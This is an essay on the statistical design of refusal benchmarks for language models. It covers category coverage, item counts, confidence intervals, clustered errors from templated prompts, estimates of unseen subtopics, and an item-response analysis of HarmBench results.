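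Whatever the design, someone has to read the rewritten items to check that they still meet the inclusion rule, because slang can make a request vaguer and a translation can lose the detail that made it harmful. Some combinations, such as a request for malware code in a small child's wording, are too contrived to include.

A designer who can test only one form of request should name that form when reporting the result. For example, the report should say "The assistant helped with 4 per cent of harmful requests written as single English commands, with no attachments and no tools" rather than "The assistant helped with 4 per cent of harmful requests."

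## How many categories, and how many requests in each

A designer with room for 440 items can spread them over many categories or test a few thoroughly. This choice is a trade-off between sampling error and coverage error. Sampling error arises because a benchmark contains only some of the requests in each category, and it shrinks as the designer adds items. Coverage error arises because some categories have no items, and adding items to the other categories doesn't reduce it.

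### A gap that more items can't close

Suppose the categories missing from a benchmark carry 20 per cent of the weight. If a model fulfils 60 per cent of the requests in those categories and 10 per cent of the rest, its true fulfilment rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 per cent, but the measured rate would be 10 per cent.

| Items | Expected score | 95% margin | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 10% | ±2.8 points | 20% |
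| 44,000 | 10% | ±0.3 points | 20% |

Using a hundred times as many items makes the margin of error a tenth as wide but doesn't make the score any less wrong. The larger benchmark may mislead readers more, since they tend to trust a narrow margin.

The coverage error is the weight of the missing categories multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.2 × 50, or 10 points. A random draw of 16 requests from the whole population would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10 points, so it would be about as accurate as an unlimited number of requests from the covered categories alone.

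A designer who knows about the gap can close it by moving 88 of the 440 items to the missing categories. This removes the 10-point error and raises the standard error only from 1.4 points to about 1.7.

Small gaps in coverage matter less to the overall score. If the missing categories carried 1 per cent of the weight, the coverage error would be half a point, well below the standard error of 1.4 points for 440 items. With 44,000 items, the standard error would be 0.14 points, and the coverage error would be the larger of the two. But in a hazard panel that reports each category separately, a missing category has no result, however little weight it carries.

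### Sixteen samples of Wikipedia

Corpus linguists have tested the effect of corpus size on a population they could examine completely. In the Wikipedia experiment, Gray and colleagues combined four ways of choosing articles with four corpus sizes to make sixteen corpora. One method drew randomly from all the articles, and another drew randomly within each category. The other two were a convenience sample and a quota sample, in which the compiler fills a fixed number of places per category without a random draw. The smallest corpora had about 53 articles, and the largest had about 53,000, or 1% of all the articles.

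They planned to compare each corpus with the whole of Wikipedia on features that ranged from very common words such as "the" to technical words such as "semiconductor" and rare grammatical structures. The range matters because one corpus can represent a common structure well and vocabulary badly. Likewise, a benchmark can have enough items to estimate an overall rate but too few to estimate the rate in any one category.

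*The Influence of Domain and Distribution Considerations on Corpus Representativeness* (2022), a chapter of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, reports findings from a series of experimental Wikipedia corpora. Sound sampling and a large corpus gave a better picture of the operational domain, meaning the articles available for selection. When those articles differed from the whole domain, sound sampling and corpus size alone could not give accurate results for the whole domain. The resulting errors can be unpredictable, according to the chapter.

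The same is true of the invented benchmark. If the model had fulfilled 10 per cent of the missing requests too, the gap would not have affected the score. If it had fulfilled 2 per cent of them, the score would have been too high instead of too low. Nobody could tell which of these was the case from the items in the benchmark.

### How many requests one rate needs

Sample size becomes the main question once no important category is missing. Biber's 1993 paper gives a formula for the number of texts that a corpus needs:

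n = s² / (e/t)²

Here s is the standard deviation of a feature from text to text, e is the largest error the researcher will tolerate in either direction, and t is about 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. In a refusal benchmark, the model either helps with an item or doesn't, so s² is f(1 − f), where f is the fulfilment rate. A designer who expects a rate of 10 per cent and will accept an error of 3 points needs 0.09 / (0.03/1.96)², or about 384 items. Halving the tolerable error to 1.5 points requires four times as many items.

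An estimate with an error of 3 percentage points is of little use when the true rate is 1 per cent. Keeping the error within a quarter of the rate itself takes about 61 items at a rate of 50 per cent, 550 at 10 per cent and 6,100 at 1 per cent. Some of the rarest failures, which need the most items to estimate precisely, are in the most dangerous categories.

To use the formula, the designer needs a value for s before testing anything. A small pilot or an older model's results can supply a rough one. Without either, the designer can assume a rate of 50 per cent, where s is largest, and accept that the benchmark may be bigger than necessary.

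The formula also gives the number of items needed to estimate a single rate. A benchmark needs nearly 17,000 items in total to estimate the rate in each of 44 categories to within 3 percentage points, if each rate is about 10 per cent.

### Three ways to divide 440 items

Most designers have to settle for less. Here are three ways to divide 440 independent items equally among categories:

| Design | Standard error per category | Margin for the difference between two categories | Upper bound if the model helps with no items |
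|---|---|---|---|
| 44 categories of 10 | 16 points | ±44 points | 26% |
| 11 categories of 40 | 8 points | ±22 points | 7% |
| 4 categories of 110 | 5 points | ±13 points | 3% |

The two middle columns are for a true refusal rate of 50 per cent, where chance errors are largest. The last column is for a category in which the model declined every item. A model that answers 26 per cent of such requests would still decline ten in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so ten refusals rule out only answering rates above 26 per cent. In general, the upper bound u on the answering rate satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of items, so u is roughly 3/n.

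All three designs work equally well for estimating a plain average over the 440 items, with a standard error of at most 2.4 points. The 44 small categories therefore suit a claim about the overall rate across a wide range of topics. They can also expose gross failures, such as a category in which the model helps with nine requests out of ten. But ten requests are too few to show that a model is safe on self-harm, even if it refuses all of them.

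If each category has 40 requests and a model helps with none of those about self-harm, the result supports the claim that it helps with fewer than 8 per cent of such requests. The design with four categories supports comparisons between broad domains that differ by 13 points or more, but gives no separate result for self-harm.

Readers can also mistake chance results for patterns when a chart has many small categories. Suppose a model's true rate of fulfilling requests is 10 per cent in all 44 categories. With ten requests in each, it will typically refuse all ten in about 15 categories and fulfil three or more in about three others. A developer might then spend months retraining the model on those three.

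The problem gets worse if the overall grade depends on the worst category. In this example, 96 out of 100 such benchmarks would have at least one category with a rate of 30 per cent or more. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes this kind of grading, in which the worst of seven hazard grades becomes the overall grade. The working group chose it to avoid overstating a system's safety. This is reasonable with a few well-tested categories, but with 44 small ones the grade would largely reflect chance.

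A designer can also work back from the intended claim to the number of categories. Each category needs 59 items to support the claim, after a clean result, that the rate is below 5 per cent, so 440 items are enough for seven categories.

### Error bars for small categories

The usual 95 per cent interval for a rate is f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula is unsuitable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

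The formula fails most obviously when a model declines every request in a category. The formula then gives a compliance rate of 0 per cent with a margin of error of zero, even though ten refusals don't prove that the model never complies. Such results are common on refusal benchmarks. A model that complies with 5 per cent of requests in a category will decline all ten items about 60 per cent of the time.

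Bowyer and colleagues tested several formulas for confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, were also too narrow. The simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, but fulfilment rates are often close to zero, where the usual formula is least reliable. Its intervals are therefore probably worse for refusal benchmarks than they were in the simulation.

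The paper recommends two replacements. One is the Wilson interval:

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. In practice the two are close:

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
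| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9% | 0.1% to 9% |

(The upper ends for clean results are a little above the earlier 26 and 7 per cent because these intervals also allow for error in the other direction.)

A controlled comparison can use fewer items if the analyst compares the models item by item. Suppose that one model helps with 60 of 440 items and another with 44, a difference of 3.6 points. Both help with 40 of the items, so the first model alone helps with 20 and the second alone with 4. If the analyst treats the two results as separate samples, the margin of error is 4.3 points, and the difference could be due to chance. If the analyst calculates the difference for each item first, as Bowyer and colleagues describe for paired data, the margin is 2.2 points, and the first model is probably worse.

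### What a broad category hides

Merging small categories means each fulfilment rate is based on more requests, but the merged rate may be far from the rate for either topic, as it was for drugs and piracy under "illegal activities". If a model helps with 5 per cent of requests in one subtopic and 65 per cent in another, a category with 20 requests from each will have a fulfilment rate of about 35 per cent, which is 30 points away from the rate for either subtopic.

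The designer can see this problem in the results if the items still have their finer labels. With 1 fulfilment out of 20 in the first subtopic and 13 out of 20 in the second, the Wilson intervals are 1 to 24 per cent and 43 to 82 per cent. They don't overlap, so 20 items each are enough to show that the subtopics need separate rates. Rates of 5 and 15 per cent would be harder to tell apart.

It is therefore better to choose items using the fine categories and to publish rates at whatever level has enough items. Two of SORRY-Bench's four domains have 50 items each, and the others have 150 and 190. The standard error of the rate is at most about 7 percentage points for the two smaller domains and 4 for the two larger ones, compared with 16 for a single category. A domain's rate still needs a warning when the rates for its categories clearly differ.

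### Sharing the items out

Categories need not all have the same number of items. For an overall score R = Σ wₖfₖ with independent items, the variance is

Var(R) = Σ wₖ² fₖ(1 − fₖ) / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of items in category k. The standard error is the square root of the variance. For a fixed total, it is smallest when each category's share of the items is proportional to wₖ√(fₖ(1 − fₖ)), its weight times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. A category gets more items if it counts for more or if the model's responses to it are less predictable.

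In an invented example, fraud has a weight of 60 per cent and a fulfilment rate of 2 per cent, harassment has 30 and 5 per cent, and weapons has 10 and 40 per cent. The overall score is 6.7 per cent. A designer could divide 440 items in three ways:

| | Items on fraud | Items on harassment | Items on weapons | Standard error of the overall score | 95% margin for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
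| In proportion to weight | 264 | 132 | 44 | 1.07 points | ±14.5 points |
| Weight times standard deviation | 186 | 145 | 109 | 0.95 points | ±9.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 147 | 147 | 146 | 0.97 points | ±7.9 points |

The choice between equal numbers of requests per category and proportional allocation hardly affects the overall score. Equal numbers nearly halve the margin of error for weapons, and widen the margin for fraud only from 1.7 to 2.3 points. They are usually the sensible choice when readers will look at each category by itself, because they guarantee every category the same minimum precision.

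Another reason to prefer equal numbers is that the optimal allocation depends on the model. If the next model fulfils 40 per cent of fraud requests and 2 per cent of weapons requests, the items will be in the wrong categories. A pilot can also mislead the designer. If the model declines all ten weapons items in a pilot, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule gives weapons no items in the full benchmark. Adding one imaginary fulfilment and one imaginary refusal gives a safer estimate of the fulfilment rate, 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent.

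Giving every category the same number of items makes the overall score less precise when one category has much of the weight. Suppose that one of 44 categories has half the weight, the other 43 share the rest equally, and the rate in every category is 10 per cent. With ten items per category, the overall score has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 if the same 440 items are divided in proportion to weight. One reasonable compromise is to set a minimum for every category, such as 20 items, and divide the remaining items by weight. Under any allocation, the overall score must still weight categories by their intended weights, not their item counts.

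### Templates and paraphrases

All of these calculations assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence, but templates make it easy to produce thousands of items that aren't. For MLCommons v0.5, experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, of which 550 named harmful activities and 175 expressed harmful views. The working group put them into 32 templates to make 43,090 items. Some templates are questions about how to do the activity, some are questions about whether it is a good idea, and others are statements that the user has already done it.

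The working group used templates to cover many kinds of interaction and to test whether a model's behaviour holds up when the wording changes. It acknowledged that the method scales well but lacks diversity. A model that recognises a scam as harmful in one template will probably recognise it in most of the others, so a tester learns less from the second response than from the first.

If each fragment produces m items, the number of independent items that would be equally informative is

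n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for items that share a fragment. It is 0 if the response to one item doesn't help predict the responses to the others, and 1 if the model always treats them alike. MLCommons v0.5 has an average of 59.4 items per fragment. If ρ is 0.5, a value assumed for illustration, the 43,090 items are equivalent to 43,090 / 30.2, or about 1,430, independent items. The figure would be about 6,300 if ρ were 0.1 and 800 if it were 0.9.

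More templates from the working group would barely help, because n_eff can never exceed the number of fragments divided by ρ, which is 1,450 here. At the same correlation, SORRY-Bench's 8,800 rewritten items are worth about 840 independent ones. A second version of a request is worth a third of a new request at this correlation, and all versions after that are together worth only two thirds. A designer who can add more items should usually write new requests instead of new versions.

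Even 1,430 is too high for a plain average over the MLCommons items, because the fragments are far from equally represented. The templates for hate also insert the names of many protected groups. As a result, hate accounts for 27,250 items, or 63 per cent of the total, and 26,530 of those come from just 65 fragments. When fragments produce different numbers of items, the formula becomes

n_eff = n² / (n(1 − ρ) + ρ Σ mᵢ²)

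where mᵢ is the number of items from fragment i. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives at most about 330 independent items. The correlation might be lower for hate than for other hazards, since a model may respond differently depending on which group the request names.

MLCommons didn't use a plain average over all the items, so the imbalance did not distort its overall grades. But the hate items provide less information about hate than their number suggests. If the items are spread evenly over the fragments for each type of user, the hate test is worth about 140 independent items and the self-harm test about 170, although the hate test has 15 times as many items.

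Some grades required more precision than this. A system was graded "low risk" on a hazard if no more than 0.1 per cent of its responses were unsafe. To support that figure statistically, a test would need about 3,000 independent items with no unsafe responses. With no unsafe responses to the 1,810 self-harm items, the upper bound on the unsafe response rate would be 0.17 per cent if the items were independent, and about 1.7 per cent if they were equivalent to 170 independent items. The working group called v0.5 a proof of concept and told readers not to use it to assess real systems.

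### Calculating clustered error bars

Once the results are in, nobody has to guess the correlation. The analyst can calculate a clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Miller:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ))

Here y is 1 if the model helped with an item and 0 if it didn't, and ȳ is the average. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items that share a fragment. If the model tends to treat those items alike, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

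Suppose a benchmark has ten requests in four wordings each. The model helps with all four wordings of two requests and declines the other eight, so its fulfilment rate is 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent. The usual standard error is 6.3 points. The sum over pairs is 19.2, so the clustered standard error is 12.6 points. Ten separate items would give the same standard error, so the 30 extra items add no precision.

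The same correction applies when a tester sends one item several times. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars from item-by-item results, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. If the standard error is three times as large, the benchmark is only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent items.

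The clustered formula is an approximation that needs plenty of data. In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals, like the usual ones, contained the true rate less often than they should. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both the overall rate and how much the clusters vary. When a category has only five or six fragments, though, writing more fragments helps most.

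### Designs in use

The benchmarks below range from ten items per category to several thousand. The last column gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the fulfilment rate when a model declines every item in a category of average size. This bound assumes that all items are independent, so it is too low for benchmarks built from templates or rewordings. For example, AIR-Bench's 18 prompts per narrow category come from about six basic prompts. If the rewordings added no information, the bound would be 39 per cent instead of 15. For MLCommons v0.5, which has about 104 fragments per hazard, it would be 2.9 per cent instead of 0.05.

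AIR-Bench appears twice because the same prompts support different claims at different levels of its taxonomy. A clean result in one of its 314 narrow categories proves little, but a clean result in a category one level up is fairly strong evidence about that category's mix of prompts.

| Benchmark | Items | Categories | Items per category | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
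| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 | 26% |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 200 | 14 | 14 on average | 19% |
| AIR-Bench 2024, narrowest level | 5,694 | 314 | 18 on average | 15% |
| SafetyFlow, subcategories | 23,446 | 265 | 88 on average | 3.3% |
| Pool of Wang and colleagues | 875 | 9 | 97 on average | 3.0% |
| AIR-Bench 2024, next level up | 5,694 | 45 | 127 on average | 2.3% |
| AlbanianLLMSafety | 2,951 | 11 | 268 on average | 1.1% |
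| SoSBench | 3,000 | 6 | 500 | 0.6% |
| AILuminate v1.0, official set | 12,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 43,090 | 7 | 6,156 on average (1,810 to 27,250) | 0.05% |

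## Checking whether the coverage is good enough

A benchmark can have clear categories and plenty of items and still miss part of its target population. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only risks that their designers defined in advance, so a risk that nobody listed stays untested. Designers can look for such gaps in several ways, ranging from checks that take two readers a few days to ones that need results from dozens of models.

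### Sorting fresh requests

The designer collects a few hundred requests that meet the inclusion rule, from a source that played no part in building the taxonomy, and has two people sort them. Requests that fit no category go into a leftover pile, and the pile's share of the sample is the leftover share. (The designers of SORRY-Bench used an "Others" pile while building their categories, but they filled it from the older benchmarks that had supplied the categories.)

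Requests from a later date are a good fresh source for checking coverage. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) presents a taxonomy of programmers' difficulties with security testing, built from forum questions posted up to August 2025. The researchers then sorted later questions to see whether each one fitted an existing subcategory.

*An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (2025), a guide to sorting texts with language models, accepts a taxonomy as comprehensive if fewer than 5 per cent of texts are left over as "Orphans" that fit no category. This threshold is too lenient for a refusal benchmark. If SORRY-Bench's 44 categories were equally common, each would contain 2.3 per cent of requests, so a taxonomy could lack two of them and still pass. The guide also recommends reading the leftovers for a shared theme. This is more useful than the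 threshold, because ten leftovers probably need their own category if they are about the same subject but may not if they are unrelated.

Sample size matters too. If none of 200 sampled requests is left over, the true share of such requests could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

Broad categories can make the leftover share look better than it should, because few requests fall outside them. One way to avoid this is to label the requests without looking at the taxonomy. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their annual reports, used a language model to invent its own labels for 100 passages about risk. The model processed 96 of them and produced 107 labels, many near-duplicates. The researchers merged these into eight themes and found no sign that their ten categories had missed anything. But four of the ten categories didn't occur in the sample, so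 the exercise couldn't test those.

A designer can also repeat the check whenever new material appears. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updatable version of AIR-Bench, an AI agent compares each fragment of a new policy with the existing narrow categories and either assigns it to one of them or proposes a new category. A second agent checks the proposals against the full list to prevent duplicates, and the system gives its reasoning for people to review. This method finds only risks already written into a policy, just as a sample from a chat log covers only what people type into that product.

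### Estimating what is still unseen

A request can fit a category and still belong to a subtopic that no benchmark item represents. A new kind of rental scam, for example, fits under fraud, so it doesn't show up among the requests that fit no category. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that can estimate how common such unseen subtopics are.

The sorters label each request in a random sample with its subtopic and count the requests that are the only ones of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is

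unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of these single requests and n is the size of the sample. If 30 of 1,000 requests are the only ones of their subtopic, about 3 per cent of requests from that source belong to subtopics that the sample doesn't contain.

This works because a request drawn at random from the sample has a 30 in 1,000 chance of having a subtopic that none of the other 999 share. The next request to arrive is in almost the same position, but it has 1,000 earlier requests to match instead of 999, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

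Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the estimate for the chance that a user meets a software fault that no tester reported. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 per cent and the true figure 7.7 per cent. They call the estimate an upper bound, but that holds only on average. The estimate was below the true figure in 43 per cent of the simulated samples of that size.

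The margin of error depends partly on f₂, the number of subtopics that occur exactly twice. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n. If f₂ is 15, the 95 per cent margin is about ±1.5 percentage points. A stricter guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work, holds for any mix of subtopics and allows an error of 16 points at this sample size. f₁ and f₂ also give a rough minimum for the number of unseen subtopics, f₁²/2f₂, which is 30 here. Each unseen subtopic would account for about one request in 1,000 on average.

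The sample has to contain requests as users sent them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that their interpretation of the estimate does not hold for a curated list with one entry per fault. The estimate is 100 per cent on such a list, because every entry is the only one of its kind, and zero on a benchmark with ten requests for each subtopic, regardless of what users ask.

The estimate also depends on how finely the sorters divide the subtopics. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 everyday activities into 44 and then 78 more specific states, a larger share of the data fell in states with too few examples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in text, where counting paraphrases as separate units inflates the number of single cases. The designer should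 therefore fix the level of detail before sorting and publish it with the estimate.

Most importantly, the estimate measures frequency, and a rare subtopic can be the most dangerous. Suppose that minor scams make up 2.99 percentage points of the unseen 3 per cent, that requests about a certain weapon make up the other 0.01, and that one weapon request is as serious as 1,000 scams. The weapon then accounts for 77 per cent of the unseen danger, but the estimate would be almost the same without it. Pal and colleagues define a version of the estimate that weights each state by its risk, but nobody can assign a weight to a subtopic they haven't thought of.

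### Comparing shares with a reference

For a usage estimate, the designer can compare the benchmark's mix of categories with that of a reference, such as a random sample of harmful requests from the product's log. The same people should sort both, using the same definitions. Here is an invented example:

| | Benchmark | Log | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Harassment | 30% | 30% | 30% |
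| Weapons | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence summarises the difference in one number, and *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it to compare survey answers from models with those from people. It measures how far each column is from the midpoint and averages the two results:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

In this formula, p is a category's share in the benchmark, q is its share in the log, and m is the midpoint of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 bits for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with no category in common. For the benchmark, the sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.168. For the log, it is 0.192. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.18 bits.

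Differences can be this large in practice. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions for a university's question-answering system with questions from students, and reports a divergence of 0.203 bits. Class schedules accounted for 27.0 per cent of the students' questions but only 8.3 per cent of the synthetic ones. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that climate benchmarks concentrate on a narrow range of topics, while real users' questions are spread over many.

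A small divergence can hide a missing category. If self-harm makes up 2 per cent of the log and the benchmark has no items on it but otherwise matches the log's proportions, the divergence is only 0.01 bits. Chance alone can produce more than that, since a random sample of 440 requests from 44 equally common categories would typically differ from its source by about 0.018 bits. The designer should therefore list every category that has requests in the reference and none in the benchmark, whatever the divergence.

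It also helps to compare the categories one by one, with a margin of error for each difference. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) does this for three sources: the risks that developers name when they publish a model, a research database of risks, and news reports of AI incidents. News reports can reveal harms that never appear in a chat log, but journalists choose incidents that will interest readers, regardless of how common they are.

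For a hazard panel, whose weights reflect danger, only the missing categories are a cause for concern.

### Asking outside experts

In psychological testing, a test has content validity if its content represents all the important aspects of what it measures, as Bean and colleagues define the term. Test developers usually check this by asking experts who did not write the test to rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4. An item's content validity index is the share of experts who rate it 3 or 4. A common rule for panels of six or more is to keep items that score at least 0.78, which on a panel of six takes at least five experts. If each of the six tossed a coin to decide whether to rate an item 3 or higher, the item would pass 11 per cent of the time.

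Experts reviewing a refusal benchmark need to see the claim it is meant to support and the category definitions, as well as the items. An investigator who sees only a list of fraud requests can judge whether they concern fraud, but not whether they are appropriate for supporting a claim about a bank's customers.

Relevance ratings can't reveal missing topics, because experts rate only the items they are shown. The designer should therefore ask them, before showing them the taxonomy, to list the requests they would expect in each category, since people who have seen a list tend to think of similar items.

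The overlap between experts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of request they all missed. Suppose one fraud investigator names 20 kinds and another names 16, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 24 different kinds. The second investigator named 60 per cent of the first one's kinds. If the second's 16 are also 60 per cent of all kinds, there are about 27, and both investigators missed about three. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many faults a group of inspectors has missed. The estimate will be too low if the experts share the same training and so overlook the same things.

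The main advantage of experts is that they can name rare but serious topics. A toxicologist may know of a danger that no user of a chatbot has asked about yet, so no sample from the chatbot's log could reveal it.

But experts can all miss the same thing. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* covers 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and related frameworks. Only 15 describe the user's own situation, and none of those covers ongoing harm to the user by another person. More than 30 child-safety experts helped develop one of the frameworks, KORA, yet its category for neglect and harm at home covers what the model must not say, not what is happening to the child. A child's request for help doesn't belong in a refusal benchmark, but the example shows that comparing a taxonomy with 16 others may not reveal what they all lack.

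A panel should include people who encounter the harm in different ways, such as police officers, support workers and people whom criminals have targeted. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, tested whether workers could use its categories and compared them with ten existing classifications. The existing classifications covered risks to society well but missed many workplace risks.

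### Maps of meaning

An embedding model turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Other software can reduce each list to two numbers, so every request becomes a point on a map. Designers use these maps to look for clusters and empty areas.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, mapped prompts from AILuminate, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, GretelAI and WildGuardMix, and used the k-means algorithm to divide them into six clusters. GPT-4 suggested labels for the clusters based on a few prompts from each. The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

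Their silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was 0.470. For each point, let a be its average distance from the other points in its cluster and b its average distance from the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average. A value near 1 means that a point is deep inside its own cluster, 0 means that it is on the border between two, and a negative value means that it is closer to another cluster. A point with a silhouette of 0.47 is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one, so the clusters are distinct but not sharply so.

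Even that may be generous, because Bennion and colleagues measured the distances after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions with a program called UMAP, which tends to pull similar points together and can distort distances. They also tried several settings and chose among those with the highest scores. The number six isn't firm either, since one of their two methods for choosing it pointed to five.

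Prompt length is another complication. The median prompt is between 55 and 136 characters long in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. Some of the distance between benchmarks on the map may therefore reflect length and style rather than subject. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the benchmarks' largely Western views of harm may have skewed the categories.

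A silhouette score also can't measure completeness. If someone deleted every self-harm prompt, the remaining clusters could be just as well separated as before.

Jiang and colleagues compared SoSBench with two older benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, by plotting 300 prompts from each on a map made with t-SNE. They concluded from the wider spread of SoSBench's points that it is more diverse and covers regions that the others don't. SoSBench probably does contain requests unlike those in the other two, because it was designed around scientific hazards that they barely cover.

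The width of the spread is much weaker evidence. The program is designed to keep similar points close together, but the area that a group occupies on its maps has no fixed meaning. SoSBench's vocabulary is also varied by design. For each hazardous substance, Jiang and colleagues collected synonyms, trade names and chemical formulas, and built prompts around those as well as the common name. Two prompts that ask for the same thing under different names could therefore be far apart on the map. The benchmark could also spread across the whole map without containing any requests about stalking, for example.

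An empty area on a map is just as hard to interpret, because it may be a gap in the benchmark or there may be no requests that belong there.

Embeddings are more useful for deciding what to read. *Aegis2.0* (2025) compares its dataset with WildGuardMix and lists the topics that are well represented in one but thin in the other. A designer can similarly take a fresh sample of requests from a log, find the most similar benchmark item for each, and read the hundred requests with the worst matches. The comparison should use the full embeddings, not the flattened map. Some of those hundred requests will just be oddly worded, but others may belong to a missing subtopic.

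### Patterns in models' responses

The most demanding check is to test whether the items within a category draw similar patterns of responses across many models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that runs several safety benchmarks on the same models and averages the scores.

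Four of the leaderboard's five datasets seemed to measure refusal, but three were saturated, meaning nearly every model passed nearly every item. Average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest's harmful prompts were between 92 and 94 per cent. A saturated set may still help test weaker models, but it can't show how the stronger ones differ. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, may also be close to saturation. A Stanford catalogue of test results lists it as saturated, and 8 of the 31 models in the catalogue's data gave the same kind of response to every item.

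That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues had usable results for 81 models on 398 of its 400 items. HarmBench classifies its items by type and by topic. The types are 199 "standard" items that ask directly for something harmful, 99 "contextual" items that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 items that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Of the seven topics, copyright is the largest and general harm, with 22 items, is the smallest. The copyright items are the same in both classifications.

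Stewart and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which test developers use to separate the ability of the people who take a test from the difficulty of its questions. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's refusal ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates able models from less able ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In a one-factor version, each model has a single ability for all items. In a three-factor version, it has a separate ability for each type.

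To compare the versions, they hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to the actual result.

| Method of prediction | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| The average pass rate for every item | about 0.63 |
| One factor, best version | 0.322 |
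| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, by topic | 0.255 |

(The first row is a simple calculation from the 67 per cent pass rate.) The three-factor version beat the best one-factor version in all five repetitions, so one ability is not enough to explain the results. Still, the first factor accounts for most of the improvement over the average pass rate.

Copyright items stood apart most clearly. Their correlation was 0.451 with standard items and 0.603 with contextual ones, while standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785 (1 would mean that two abilities always rise and fall together). This is probably because a model can reproduce a text only if it memorised it in training, which has little to do with whether it recognises a request as harmful. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two factors still predicted better than one, but only slightly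 (0.278 against 0.293).

They then looked for items on which the developer seemed to matter by sorting the models into three bands of estimated ability and comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. The test flagged 13 items when they estimated one ability per model for the whole benchmark, but only one when they estimated a separate ability for each type of request. Many of the apparent differences between developers may therefore come from mixing different types of request in one score.

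That conclusion is tentative. Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate abilities come from the same items that the test examines, so they could hide a real difference between developers. There were only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and models from one company share much of their training. Two language models acted as judges, and an item counted as passed only if both gave it full marks. The results apply to one release of the leaderboard, and the pattern might change with other models or HarmBench's own grader. The analysis rules out a single factor but doesn't establish how many there are.

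The clearest lesson for category design is to report copyright separately. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 items, so it can hide large differences in the other categories. Suppose one model passes 268 of the other 298 items and no copyright items, while another passes only 168 of the others and all 100 copyright items. Both score 67 per cent, although the second fails more than four times as many of the non-copyright items.

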